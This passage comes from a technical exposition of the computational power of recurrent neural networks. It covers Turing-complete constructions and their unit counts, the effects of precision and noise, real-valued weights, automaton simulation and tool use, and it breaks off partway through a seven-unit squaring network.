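The fourth layer feeds back into the first. Like the loop in the three-unit parity network, this loop carries several separate computations. One of the four is the intended simulation. The other three start from zeros, which also encode the starting state with two empty stacks, so they simulate the same machine on an empty input. If the machine halts on an empty input, the unit that signals halting could turn on much too early.

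A four-phase counter prevents this:

y1 ← σ(y2)  
y2 ← σ(y3)  
y3 ← σ(y4)  
y4 ← σ(1 − y2 − y3 − y4).

The units y1 to y4 start at zero, and y4 turns on first. The 1 then moves through y3 and y2 to y1, and y4 turns on again one update later. The network adds M(y2 − 1), where M is a large constant, to the sum inside the halting unit. The halting unit can therefore turn on only at every fourth update, when its value belongs to the intended simulation.

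### Loading the input and sending the output

A network with binary input and output lines also has to turn a sequence of bits into a stack value, and later turn a stack value back into bits. One input line carries the bits u. A second line, v, is 1 while the bits are arriving and 0 afterwards. The unit

w ← σ(w/4 + u/2 + 1/4 + v − 1)

pushes u onto a stack at every update as long as v is 1. The last symbol of the input comes first, so that the first symbol ends up on top. For the input 1, 0, 1, the value of w goes from 3/4 to 7/16 to 55/64. When v drops to 0, the sum becomes negative and w returns to 0.

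Four more units detect when v drops, pass the finished number to the main network once, and switch on a start signal that stays on. The main network receives all its constants through this signal, so it remains at zero until the whole input is ready.

To send the output, the network has to pop one symbol per update. Normally this would take two updates, because popping requires the top symbol, which a unit must first read. Siegelmann and Sontag avoid the delay by calculating the next top symbol from the old stack value. Substituting 4q − 2i − 1 for q in the reading formula gives

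q ← σ(4q − 2i − 1)  
i ← σ(16q − 8i − 6).

Starting from q = 55/64 and i = 1, the pair (q, i) becomes (7/16, 0), then (3/4, 1), then (0, 0). The first three values of i are the symbols 1, 0, 1 in order. The output part has ten units, including one that signals when the output is valid. An eleventh unit can reset the whole network afterwards.

### The theorem and the 1,058 units

The theorem covers every function from bit strings to bit strings that a Turing machine can compute. For each such function, there is a network with rational weights that computes it, starting with all units at zero. If the Turing machine never halts on an input, the function is undefined for that input and the network's output lines stay at 0 forever. If the machine halts after T steps on an input of length n, the network starts its output after 4T + O(n) updates, where O(n) means at most a constant times n.

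Siegelmann and Sontag call this linear time. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that they mean linear in the machine's running time rather than in the length of the input. If a machine takes a million steps on an input of ten symbols, the network takes about four million updates. In practice, recurrent networks usually perform a constant number of updates per input symbol. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) identifies unlimited time between symbols and unlimited precision as two unrealistic assumptions behind the theorem.

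The network has 12s + 50 units, with 12s + 30 in the four layers, 4 in the counter, 5 in the input part and 11 in the output part. To get a universal network, Siegelmann and Sontag started from Minsky's universal Turing machine, which has seven states and four tape symbols. A method of Claude Shannon's converts it into a machine with two symbols and 63 states. The version with two stacks needs s = 84, so the universal network has 1,058 units.

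Of the network's 1,058 units, 765 are product units in the second layer, nine for each of 85 states. Storage needs few units, since one pair holds the tape at the end of each machine step. Most of the network evaluates the rule table. This part grows quickly with extra tapes because the number of possible readings multiplies. With p tapes, each state needs 9^p product units, so a two-tape machine with s = 84 would take 7,198 units in total. Siegelmann and Sontag nevertheless thought that multi-tape machines might reduce the total, since a universal machine with more tapes might need fewer states. They described 1,058 units as a very conservative estimate.

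*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) implements the construction in a four-layer version and a one-layer version. The library takes a description of a Turing machine and finds the network's weights by solving a least-squares problem over the machine's configurations, so the network needs no training. One example checks whether parentheses are balanced. Its first stack holds the unread input, and its second holds the open parentheses that have not yet been matched.

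### Fewer updates per machine step

The 1995 version of the network has 886 units. Siegelmann explains in the dissertation how it does without two layers. At any moment, three of the four possible values for each stack are 0, so the network can keep the four values in separate units instead of adding them up. As in the output part, it computes the new top symbol and the emptiness test directly from the old values. It can therefore change a stack and read it in the same update, which leaves two layers. These have 870 units for s = 84, and input and output add the other 16.

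Siegelmann and Sontag also proved in 1995 that networks can simulate Turing machines in real time, with one update per machine step. This requires a different network from the 886-unit one, whose two layers need two updates per step. To merge the two layers, Siegelmann changes the encoding from base 4 to base 40, using only the digits 31 and 39. A stack reading that should be 0 then becomes a large negative number, which outweighs all the positive readings in the same sum. A single unit can therefore check several readings without first rounding each to 0 or 1. However, the upper limit on the number of checking units rises from about nine per state to about 625.

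### Counting the units of a universal network

Published unit counts for universal networks range from nearly 100,000 down to 9, but they assume different kinds of units and very different speeds.

Pollack's 1987 universal network had a finite number of units, with linear units holding the tape and threshold units simulating the control states. The network also multiplied unit values together. Pollack conjectured that this multiplication was necessary, and the conjecture was widely accepted. According to Siegelmann, it was the basic motivation for several other researchers' work on multiplicative networks.

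Siegelmann and Sontag first refuted the conjecture in 1991, with a network of fewer than 100,000 additive units. It used three stacks that could only count. A count of n was stored as the binary fraction q = 0.11…1 with n ones, so adding one to the count changed q to q/2 + 1/2, and subtracting one changed it to 2q − 1. The network could easily tell whether a count was zero, because every count above zero was encoded as at least 1/2. But a tape with 30 binary symbols corresponds to a count of up to about a billion, and the network can change a count only by one at a time, so the slowdown is exponential.

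Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon reduced the number of units from 886 to 96, and Indyk reduced it to 25. Siegelmann and Margenstern's *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality* (1999) reports these figures for additive networks and reduces the number to nine by allowing multiplication again. In each product, at most one factor can be a fraction, and the others must be bits.

Their network simulates a tag system, a very simple machine that works on a string of letters. At each step, a tag system reads the first letter, deletes the first two letters, and appends a fixed string that depends on the letter it read. Three units hold fractions that encode the string, its length and the table of fixed strings. The other six hold bits that track the current stage and signal halting. The length unit holds 4^(−l) when the encoded string has l digits, so multiplying a new digit by this value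 puts the digit at the end of the string.

Tag systems can simulate any Turing machine, but they are much slower. Siegelmann and Margenstern note that Minsky's small universal machine also works by simulating a tag system. The networks with 1,058 and 886 units are based on that machine, so they too run other machines' programs slowly, even though they need only a few updates for each step of Minsky's machine.

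*Turing Computation with Recurrent Artificial Neural Networks* (Carmantini, beim Graben and colleagues, 2015) simulates the same machine with 259 units, some of them hard-threshold units. The network stores the machine's control state and tape as the two coordinates of a point in a square. One coordinate encodes the control state and the tape on one side of the head, and the other encodes the tape on the other side. The square is divided into 112 rectangular cells, and within each cell a machine step only stretches and shifts the coordinates. Two units per cell compute this step, 32 threshold units determine which cell the point is in, two units hold the point, and one supplies a constant. The encoding uses every digit from 0 to 3, so it has no gaps, and only units whose output jumps can read it reliably.

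Small networks can also be fast if their units can multiply. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) gives a universal network of 11 second-order units that works in real time. It has two more units than Siegelmann and Margenstern's network, but it doesn't simulate a tag system, which would make the computation longer.

### The 40-unit network

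Chung and Siegelmann (2021), in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, returned to additive saturated-linear units. They give a formula for any Turing machine with Q states and G tape symbols, which takes

2G + ⌈log₂ Q⌉ + QG + 5

units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. They apply it to a universal machine with six states and four symbols, designed by Neary and Woods, and get 8 + 3 + 24 + 5 = 40. The same paper describes a 54-unit network that works with fixed precision but has an external memory that grows.

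This network is much smaller than the one with 1,058 units for several reasons. The machine has fewer states, and the network writes the state number in binary, so three units are enough for six states. The rule depends only on the state and the symbol under the head, which leaves 24 combinations to check. The network also doesn't need to test for empty stacks, because it treats the blank part of the tape as an endless row of blank symbols. It encodes the four symbols as the digits 1, 3, 5 and 7 in base 8, with 1 for a blank. A blank stack is then 0.111… in base 8, or 1/7. Popping a blank from it gives 8/7 − 1 = 1/7 again, so the network can never run out of blanks.

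A machine step takes three updates. In the first, the 24 entry units determine which combination of state and symbol is present. The second changes the state and writes the new tape values into temporary units, and the third moves these values back to the main tape units. Two units are enough to keep track of the three phases:

c1 ← σ(1 − c1 − c2)  
c2 ← σ(c1).

The values (c1, c2) cycle from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back to (0, 0). A unit that should be active only in the first phase can use 1 − c1 − c2 as its control signal, while c1 signals the second phase and c2 the third. Simulating T machine steps takes 3T updates instead of about 4T.

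Here T counts the steps of the six-state machine itself. When that machine runs another machine's program, it may need on the order of n⁶ steps to simulate n steps of the program. Simulating 1,000 steps could then take about 10^18 steps, ignoring constant factors, and three times as many network updates. At a billion updates per second, those updates would take about 95 years.

A small universal machine keeps most of the program on its tape, where it takes no extra units but has to be read repeatedly. A network that simulates only one particular machine avoids this rereading, but it isn't always smaller. Bates's parenthesis checker, as a single-tape Turing machine, has six states and five symbols, so Chung and Siegelmann's formula gives 48 units, eight more than the universal network needs.

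The 40-unit network is the smallest that Chung and Siegelmann's formula gave for a known universal machine. They describe it as the smallest Turing-complete recurrent network up to that time, but Siegelmann and Margenstern had already credited Indyk with a network of 25 additive units.

### The standard sigmoid

All the additive networks described so far use activation functions with straight segments or jumps. Many practical recurrent networks use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that approaches its upper and lower limits but never reaches them. A sigmoid unit cannot keep a fraction unchanged or produce an exact 0 or 1, so small errors in the control bits spread to the stored data at every update.

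Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, proved that sigmoid networks can simulate any Turing machine. Their construction stores numbers in the timing of events. It uses an "alarm clock machine", which has several clocks that go off at regular intervals and a simple controller that is idle between alarms. If a clock goes off seven steps after a reference clock, it stores the number 7. To add one, the controller delays that clock by one step. It can also lengthen the clocks' periods so that larger numbers fit between one alarm and the next. To compare two numbers, the machine uses extra clocks with a slightly longer period. These go off one step later in each cycle, so they pass through every possible delay.

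The controller stores only the alarms from the last few steps. If it had to store its state for a long time, it would keep sending small errors to the rest of the network. While it is inactive, its signals settle towards constant values, and the total error stays small.

Each clock consists of two counters that take turns. A counter at v is stored as a unit value close to B^(−v), where B is a constant greater than 2. The value shrinks by a factor of about B at each update as the counter goes up, and grows again as it comes down. The sigmoid is almost straight near zero, so these multiplications are very accurate when the value is small. When the value comes back close to 1, the curve pulls it towards a fixed point, which removes some of the accumulated error. Separate units remember whether each counter is going up or down, and the sigmoid pulls each of these units towards one of two stable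 values.

Simulating T steps of a Turing machine this way can take a number of updates that grows exponentially with T. The simulation also requires exact arithmetic. Kilian and Siegelmann call it "exquisitely sensitive" to noise and rounding errors, so it doesn't show what a sigmoid network can do on a real computer. Some weights in their proof are solutions of equations involving exponentials, although they conjecture that rational weights would be enough. Their proof extends to other activation functions of a similar shape, which indicates that universality doesn't depend on the sharp corners of the saturated-linear function.

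### What nobody can predict about a network

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Since networks can simulate Turing machines, the same limit applies to questions about networks. For example, no algorithm can determine for every network whether a given unit will ever reach the value 1. If one existed, anyone could solve the halting problem by building the network for a given program and using the algorithm to check whether its halting unit ever reaches 1. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the number of units and the time needed to construct the weight matrices grow only linearly with the size of the Turing machine, so the network is easy to build.

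Siegelmann and Sontag also conclude that no algorithm can decide, for every network of the form h ← σ(Ah + b), whether it will settle, meaning reach a state that no longer changes. This follows from adding one unit to their network. The new unit switches on permanently when the halting unit turns on, and it then forces all other units to 0. The network therefore settles if the simulated machine halts, but if the machine never halts, the four-phase counter keeps running and the network never settles. An algorithm that could decide whether any such network settles could also decide whether any Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

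This mattered in practice in 1992 because researchers were using networks that settle as models of memory. Such a network starts from an incomplete pattern and settles into the complete pattern it recalls. Kilian and Siegelmann similarly conclude that no computable limit on running time holds for all sigmoid networks, so one cannot assume that a network will settle or start to repeat itself within a reasonable time.

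The result rules out a single method that works for every network and every starting state, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular network settles. Decidability also depends on the activation function. A network of hard-threshold units has only finitely many states, so one can learn everything it will ever do by running it until a state repeats. For purely linear units, Siegelmann and Sontag expected that one could decide whether a unit ever reaches a given value, though this depended on an unproved conjecture. Combining a straight segment with two flat ones, as the saturated-linear function does, is enough to make the question undecidable.

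## How much must be stored, and what changes when precision is limited?

By reusing its units over time, a small network can simulate a larger one. It still has to store everything the larger network would have stored, so each unit's value needs more digits.

### Counting bits

Suppose that a network of k units with P bits each simulates a network of N units with p bits each, and that the larger network can reach all of its 2^(Np) states. Each of these states needs its own encoding in the small network, because two states with the same encoding would also decode to the same state. The small network has at most 2^(kP) states, so

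2^(kP) ≥ 2^(Np), which means kP ≥ Np.

This inequality does not depend on time. A network of 1,000 units with 8 bits each holds 8,000 bits, so 100 units would need at least 80 bits each to simulate it, whether the simulation runs 10 times slower or 10 million times slower.

A network that never reaches most of its states is easier to simulate. A ring clock of 105 one-bit units has 2^105 possible states, but with a single 1 travelling around the ring, it visits only 105 of them. Seven bits are enough to number these 105 states.

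Some tasks require a minimum amount of memory, however the network computes. Suppose a network reads two n-bit strings, one after the other, and must decide whether they are equal. If two different first strings led to the same hidden state, the network would give the same answer for both, whatever second string followed. When the second string matched one of them, that answer would be wrong in one of the two cases. The network therefore needs at least 2^n hidden states, or n bits of memory, and extra updates cannot reduce this minimum.

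### A tape in ordinary floating-point numbers

Siegelmann and Sontag's base-4 encoding uses two bits for each binary tape symbol, twice the minimum. The extra bit creates the gaps between encoded values that let a unit read the top of the stack. Standard double-precision numbers have 53 significant bits, so one unit can hold any stack of up to 26 symbols.

If the network pushes a 1 onto a stack of 26 symbols, the exact result needs 54 bits, which the computer rounds. The rounding erases the bottom symbol. If that symbol was a 1, the rounding also adds 1 to the digit above it, and that digit no longer stands for any symbol. The top of the stack still looks normal, so the error has no effect until the network has popped nearly all the other symbols.

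The 40-unit network of Chung and Siegelmann represents an endless row of blanks by the number 1/7, which has infinitely many binary digits. The nearest double-precision number encodes only 18 blanks, after which the tape runs out.

Balcázar, Gavaldà and colleagues proved in *Some Structural Complexity Aspects of Neural Computation* that a network's precision corresponds to a Turing machine's memory. For inputs of length n and any reasonable limit S(n) of at least n, networks with rational weights and S(n) bits of precision can solve exactly the same problems as Turing machines with S(n) tape cells, up to constant factors in S(n).

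The limit must be at least n because a network receives each input symbol once and must store whatever it will need later, while a Turing machine can reread its input. If the input repeats in an endless loop, the correspondence holds for limits as low as log n. The network then stores the position of the Turing machine's head as a number and waits for the symbol at that position to arrive again. For an input of a million symbols, the position takes only 20 bits. Extra time can replace memory here only because the input repeats.

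Longer numbers also mean more work in each update. Balcázar and colleagues considered networks whose units can also divide and take the bitwise AND of two numbers. Such a network can start with 1/2 and square it 30 times in a row to get a number with more than a billion binary places. One AND of two numbers that long does a billion one-bit operations at once. If precision grows exponentially, a fixed number of these units is as powerful as a massively parallel computer. You therefore can't tell much about the hardware a network needs from its number of units unless you also know the limit on precision.

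The power of a network with a fixed number of saturated-linear units depends on its weights and precision as follows.

| Weights and precision | Power of the network |
|---|---|
| Real weights, unlimited precision | Greater than that of Turing machines |
| Rational weights, unlimited precision | Equal to that of Turing machines |
| Rational weights, precision that grows with the input | Equal to that of Turing machines with limited memory |
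| Fixed precision | Equal to that of finite automata |
| Gaussian noise in every unit | Less than that of finite automata |

### Real weights and the power beyond Turing machines

A real number has infinitely many digits, so one weight can store an infinite table of answers. Siegelmann and Sontag used this to show that networks with real weights can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

The halting problem is one example. All computer programs can be numbered, so a single number w can store which of them halt. Its nth base-4 digit is 3 if program n eventually halts and 1 if it does not. A network with w as one of its weights receives n as a row of n ones. It loads w into a register, pops one digit for each 1 after the first, and reads the top digit. These are the usual stack operations applied to an unusual weight. Balcázar and colleagues do a similar lookup with just five units.

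The same method can answer any yes–no question about bit strings if the digits of w list the answers for all strings in order of length. But there are 2^n strings of length n, so reaching the right digit can take a number of updates exponential in n.

In polynomial time, recurrent networks with real-valued weights solve exactly the problems in P/poly. A problem is in this class if each input length has a circuit that gives the right answers, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length. The circuits don't have to be producible by any algorithm, so the class includes some undecidable problems. A single real weight can store descriptions of all the circuits in order, and the network looks up the one for its input length and evaluates it.

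Conversely, circuits can simulate the networks because a run of T updates depends only on the leading digits of each weight, and the number of digits needed is proportional to T. The saturated-linear function never increases the difference between two values, so one update can multiply an error by at most W, the largest sum of absolute weights feeding into any one unit. After T updates, the error has grown by a factor of at most W^T, so keeping about T log₂ W bits of each weight, plus a few more, keeps the final error small. A circuit with these bits built in gives the same output.

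Irrational weights don't necessarily make a network more powerful. Balcázar and colleagues showed that if a Turing machine can compute the weights' digits in polynomial time, as it can for √2, the network solves only problems that ordinary computers can also solve in polynomial time (the class P). Networks whose weights have more information in their digits can solve larger classes of problems, and infinitely many distinct classes lie between P and P/poly.

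The logician Martin Davis objected that the power comes from the weights, not the network. *The ARNN model relativises P = NP and P ≠ NP* (Costa and Leong, 2013) quotes him as saying that Siegelmann had "put in the system exactly the information she wants to extract". Davis regarded the real weight as an oracle, an imaginary source of ready-made answers that a Turing machine can consult.

Costa and Leong proved that this comparison is accurate and that the weight is a rather weak oracle. An ordinary oracle can answer a question about any string of length n in one step, while the network has to read through the digits of its weight. A network with the standard sigmoid activation function can make only about log n useful queries in polynomial time. Costa and Leong still think it is worthwhile to classify networks by their weights, since a physical system might happen to have such weights. But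 they agree that nobody could program a network to exceed Turing machines this way.

Davis's objection seems right. To set w, someone would need to know in advance which programs halt. No one could check whether a physical device happened to have the right weight either, because the answer for the 100th program changes w by only about 10^−60. The theorem shows how much information an infinitely precise number can contain, but not how to obtain it.

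Rational weights cannot contain such a table, because their digits eventually repeat, so a program can generate them. Networks with rational weights and unlimited precision are therefore equivalent to Turing machines. With integer weights, a saturated-linear unit that starts at 0 and receives binary input can only output 0 or 1, so the network is a finite automaton.

### Precision that grows with the input

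Theorists also study networks whose precision grows with the input length n, a middle ground between fixed and unlimited precision. Polynomial precision allows n^c bits per unit for some constant c, and logarithmic precision allows only c log n. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary nonlinear recurrent networks with linear ones at both levels. Its main nonlinear model passes the hidden state through a small ReLU network at every update.

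With polynomial precision, nonlinear networks can solve problems as hard as any that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof stores stacks in the units' values, as Siegelmann and Sontag did. With logarithmic precision, the networks can solve problems as hard as any that a Turing machine can solve with about log n cells of working memory, where n is the input length. They cannot solve harder problems, because the values of a fixed number of units, at c log n bits each, fit in that memory.

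One of these hard problems is to determine whether arrows between numbered points lead from a start to a target. The input gives the start, the target, and the arrows, listed in order of their starting points. Each point has at most one outgoing arrow. The network can solve the problem by storing the number of the point it has reached. If it starts at point 1 and the arrows are 1→3, 2→4 and 3→5, the stored number changes to 3, stays at 3, and then changes to 5. Storing this number takes about log₂ n bits when there are n points.

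A linear recurrent network updates its state by

S[t] = A[t] S[t−1] + b[t],

where A[t] and b[t] depend on the current input but not on the state. Two updates in a row can be merged into one:

A[2](A[1]S + b[1]) + b[2] = (A[2]A[1])S + (A[2]b[1] + b[2]).

A parallel computer can therefore merge 1,024 updates in ten rounds, first merging them in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. A nonlinear network generally has to carry out its updates one after another, because the activation function applied between them prevents merging.

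Merrill and colleagues measured this difference by the depth of the circuits needed to simulate each kind of network, because depth determines how long a fully parallel computation takes. For linear networks, the depth grows only slightly faster than log n, where n is the input length, even with polynomial precision. Nonlinear networks with logarithmic precision probably need a depth proportional to (log n)². For inputs of 64,000 to a million symbols, log n is 16 to 20 and (log n)² is 256 to 400. If nonlinear networks have polynomial precision, no fixed power of log n is likely to be enough. These gaps depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory.

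If these conjectures are right, linear networks cannot solve the arrow problem for all input lengths, even with polynomial precision. Nonlinear networks can solve it with only logarithmic precision.

Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on the arrow problem with up to 100 points and tested them with up to 300. All of them did well on the sizes used in training. On larger sizes, the nonlinear network stayed almost perfect, while three linear models (RWKV-7, DeltaNet and Mamba) and a transformer, which is not recurrent, became much less accurate. Numbering 300 points takes only nine bits, so precision was not a limiting factor in this experiment. The results support the predicted difference between linear and nonlinear updates, although a network can also fail on longer inputs because training found the wrong weights.

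### Storing the rule of an automaton

At fixed precision, a network is a finite automaton, and its weights must encode the automaton's rule. Horne and Hush calculate that an arbitrary rule for m states takes about m log m bits. For a million states, that is about 20 million bits, while storing the current state takes only 20 bits.

Minsky's construction simulates an m-state finite automaton with a number of threshold units proportional to m. *Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets* (Alon, Dewdney and Ott, 1991) was the first paper to improve on this. It showed that at most about m^(3/4) units are needed, and that some automata need at least about (m log m)^(1/3).

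The cube root in the lower bound of Alon and colleagues comes from counting threshold functions. A threshold unit with k inputs can compute 2^(ck²) different functions, where c lies between two constants (Šíma, 2008, *Computational Resources in Neural Network Models*). One unit's weights can therefore encode about k² bits of the rule, and the weights of a network of k units can encode about k³ bits. Since the network must encode at least m log m bits, k must be at least about (m log m)^(1/3).

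The weights need high precision to encode so much. Some threshold functions require integer weights with about k log k bits each. The lower bound rises to about √m when each weight has only about log k bits.

Horne and Hush found constructions with about √m units for an automaton with m states, as did Indyk (1995) in *Optimal simulation of automata by neural nets*. Horne and Hush treat the automaton's rule as a logic function that takes the log₂ m bits of the state and one input bit, and returns the new state and one output bit. Oleg Lupanov proved that about √m threshold units can compute any function of this size. Šíma notes that four layers are enough, so each step of the automaton takes a few network updates.

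The next table gives the formulas for a million states. It leaves out constant factors, so the numbers are only good for comparison.

| Quantity | Formula | For m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to number the states | log₂ m | 20 |
| Lower bound on units of Alon and colleagues | (m log₂ m)^(1/3) | 271 |
| Units in the constructions of Horne and Hush and Indyk | √m | 1,000 |
| Units if all weights are 1 or −1 | √(m log₂ m) | 4,464 |
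| Units in the construction of Alon and colleagues | m^(3/4) | 31,623 |
| Units in Minsky's construction | m | 1,000,000 |

Horne and Hush point out that limiting the weights to 1 and −1 raises the number of units by a factor of only eight, even for an automaton with 18 × 10^18 states. Limiting the number of connections is a bigger obstacle because it makes the number of units proportional to m again. Alon and colleagues consider such limits almost unavoidable in practice, so the large savings may be hard to achieve in hardware.

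### Noise

Limited precision causes rounding errors that are the same every time, but physical devices also have random errors. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied networks in which noise randomly shifts the hidden state after every update. They required only that such a network be right with a probability that exceeds 1/2 by some fixed amount.

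Maass and Orponen proved that under these conditions a network can recognise only what a finite automaton can, even with real weights and unlimited time. This holds however small the noise is, provided that its probability distribution is reasonably smooth. Noise turns each hidden state into a probability distribution over possible states. If the distributions for two states almost coincide, the network will behave in almost the same way after both, so it cannot reliably distinguish them. Because unit values are bounded, only finitely many of these distributions can be clearly different from one another.

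Small errors can easily corrupt the base-4 stack. A gap of width 4^(−k) separates the two possible values of the kth digit. Noise that can shift a value by 0.001 in either direction can cross the gap for the fifth digit, which is just under 0.001 wide, so only the first four symbols are safe. Each pop also makes the error four times larger.

Single bits survive noise much better, because the network can repair them. A unit that computes σ(2x − 1/2) turns every value up to 1/4 into exactly 0 and every value of at least 3/4 into exactly 1, so it removes errors of up to 1/4 at every update. Maass and Orponen proved that for every finite automaton there is a noise level such that a network can simulate the automaton without error if no random shift exceeds that level.

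Gaussian noise, the usual model of random error, has no maximum size. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, showed that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise in every unit cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0, which a finite automaton can do with just three states. For each noisy network there is a number r such that, for any string of at least r symbols, the answer depends only on the last r, so the first symbol of a longer string has no effect. Such a network can still recognise strings that end with 0.

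The proof works because a large random shift can take the network from any state to any region of its state space. At every update, there is at least a small probability c that the next state is unrelated to the current one. The probability that this has never happened after r updates is at most (1 − c)^r. With c = 0.01, a network that has to be right 90% of the time cannot use information more than 23 updates old.

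In practice, c can be so small that this limit doesn't matter. Suppose a threshold unit copies its own bit at every update, and the bit flips if the noise exceeds 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the unit loses its bit about once in 3.5 million updates. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the probability of losing the bit in any one update is about 10^−545. The theorem applies to both cases, but only the first unit would fail during its lifetime. However, even the smaller amount of noise almost immediately destroys all but the first few digits of a stored fraction.

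### Memory outside the network

A fixed-precision network can be Turing-complete if it has access to memory that can grow. Chung and Siegelmann added two "growing memory modules" to their design, one for each half of the tape. Each unit then stores at most p symbols, where p can be as low as 2. Operating the modules takes 14 more units, which brings the network from 40 units to 54.

Each module is a stack of stored unit values. The network has a push unit and a pop unit. If the push unit is above 0 after an update, the module puts the unit's value on the stack and resets the unit to 0. If the network sets the pop unit to 0, the module removes the top value from the stack and copies the next value into the pop unit.

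Suppose p = 3 and one half of the tape has eight symbols. The two closest to the head are in an ordinary tape unit, and the other six are in the module as two values of three symbols each. A "guard" unit counts the symbols in the tape unit. If the head moves toward them and uses up both, the tape unit takes the next three from the module. If the head moves the other way and the tape unit already has three symbols when another arrives, those three go into the module as a single value.

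Each machine step still takes three updates, however long the tape is, because the network uses only the top of each stack. But the modules are not part of the recurrent network, so a separate mechanism has to create and remove storage during the computation, much as a Turing machine's finite control relies on an external tape.

Without the modules, the network must have enough units for the whole tape from the start. Chung and Siegelmann show that a tape of F cells takes on the order of F/p units, which is consistent with the bit-count bound. If the network could add units during the run, it could also simulate a faster universal machine with several tapes. It would run any program of T steps in on the order of T log T updates, whereas their small universal networks take on the order of T⁶.

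Language models now often use external tools such as calculators and code interpreters, so it matters which tools add computing power in this sense. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a recurrent model with B bits of state as a finite automaton with at most 2^B states. The automaton sends commands to a tool and receives replies, both from fixed finite lists.

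A tool with a fixed amount of memory adds no computational power in principle, because a slightly larger model could store the tool's state together with its own and calculate the replies itself. If the tool has M possible states, the model needs about log₂ M additional bits of hidden state, or about 20 bits for a calculator with a million possible states. Training a model to do the calculator's work might still be very difficult.

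A single tape of unlimited length is enough to make the model Turing-complete, even if the only commands are to read a cell, write to it, and move one cell left or right. The model then needs only enough bits to store the simulated machine's state and the symbol it has just read. Zubić and colleagues also show that a model without tools needs 2^n states to compare two n-bit strings, while one small model with a tape can do it for every n. Since 2^n states take only n bits to store, the tape saves about 100 bits of hidden state for 100-bit strings.

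These results also require the tool's interface to be simple. If a tool with one bit of memory could set that bit to any function of the input, the bit could hold the answer to an undecidable problem, and the model would only have to read it. Zubić and colleagues exclude such tools by requiring a fixed-memory tool to read its input one symbol at a time, as a finite automaton does. Davis objected to real weights because they can hide answers in a similar way.

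### Are real networks only finite automata?

Every real network has a fixed number of units and limited precision, so it is a finite automaton. Real computers are finite automata too, which is the usual reply to people who conclude that the Turing-completeness theorems are irrelevant to real networks. Siegelmann used the digital computer as the standard example of an automaton, with the complete contents of its memory and registers as its state. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits of state, and describing it as an automaton with 2^137,000,000,000 states is rarely helpful.

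The reply is correct, but it doesn't make networks and computers equivalent. Adding memory to a computer doesn't require changing its programs, and the same sorting program works for ten names or ten million. This makes the Turing machine a good model of a computer. A network that stores its tape in double-precision numbers can hold only 26 symbols on each side of the head, and adding units does not extend the tape unless someone redesigns the network. Software can store each unit's value with as many digits as necessary, but then the units are expandable memories, and each update takes longer as the numbers grow.

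Calling a network a finite automaton is also not very informative. A network of 1,000 units with 32 bits each has up to 10^9,633 states, more than enough to do many tasks on inputs of limited length that no finite automaton can do on inputs of every length. The practical limit depends on how quickly the required precision grows with the length of the input. To decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, a network only has to count, and a ReLU unit in double precision can count exactly to 2^53, or about nine quadrillion. If the same unit has to remember the string itself in base 4, it can store at most 26 symbols exactly.

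## Can a fixed network reach any accuracy by running longer?

Unlike a network that simulates a Turing machine, which works on symbols and gives answers that are either right or wrong, a network that computes a real-valued function such as x² or cos x only has to come close to the right value. Running it longer could make its answer more accurate without changing the network. Hutter and colleagues built networks that do this for polynomials, and Abadie and colleagues did the same for all continuous functions on the interval from −1 to 1.

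### The order of the choices

The classical approximation theorems for neural networks date from 1989. They start from a function f and an error tolerance ε, and then provide a network whose output stays within ε of f. Anyone who later needs a smaller error has to build another network, usually a larger one. The structure of these theorems is:

for every f, for every ε, there is a network that approximates f to within ε.

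The new theorems exchange the last two parts:

for every f, there is a network that, for every ε, approximates f to within ε.

The network receives x at the first step and zeros afterwards. For every ε, there must be a time t0 after which the output stays within ε of f(x) for all x in the interval at once. Only t0 may depend on ε, so the same network must work for every ε. *Recurrent neural network approximation theory* (Hutter, 2025) calls this a "reversed quantifier order", because the quantifier "there is" (a network) comes before the quantifier "for every" (ε).

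### Why the running time has to grow

The graph of a ReLU network's output consists of straight pieces. With m units, each update can multiply the number of pieces by at most m + 1, so after n updates the graph has at most (m + 1)^n pieces. Approximating x² to within ε between −1 and 1 takes at least 1/√(2ε) pieces.

Abadie and colleagues combine these two facts into a trade-off between size and time. For an error of 10^−12, the graph needs at least 707,107 pieces, so a network that stops after two updates must have at least 840 units, and one that stops after four must have at least 28. If the running time is fixed, the number of units must grow without limit as ε shrinks. A network with a fixed number of units can only reach a smaller error by running longer. With seven units, an error of 10^−12 takes at least seven updates.

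### Squaring with seven units

Hutter and colleagues give a seven-unit network that reaches this accuracy in 20 updates. It relies on a known connection between squaring and the tent map T, which the load–run–hold network also applied repeatedly. For x between 0 and 1,

x² = x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64 − …

Starting from 0.3, the tent map gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing these values by 4, 16, 64 and 256 and subtracting the results one by one from 0.3 gives 0.15, 0.10, 0.09375 and 0.090625, which approach the correct value of 0.3² = 0.09.

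The network computes one more term of this sum at every update:

p ← ρ(x)  
n ← ρ(−x)  
a ← ρ(p + n + a/2 − b)  
b ← ρ(p + n + a/2 − b − c)  
s ← ρ(p + n + s − a/2 + b)  
c ← ρ(c/4 − e/2 + 1/2)  
e ← ρ(1).

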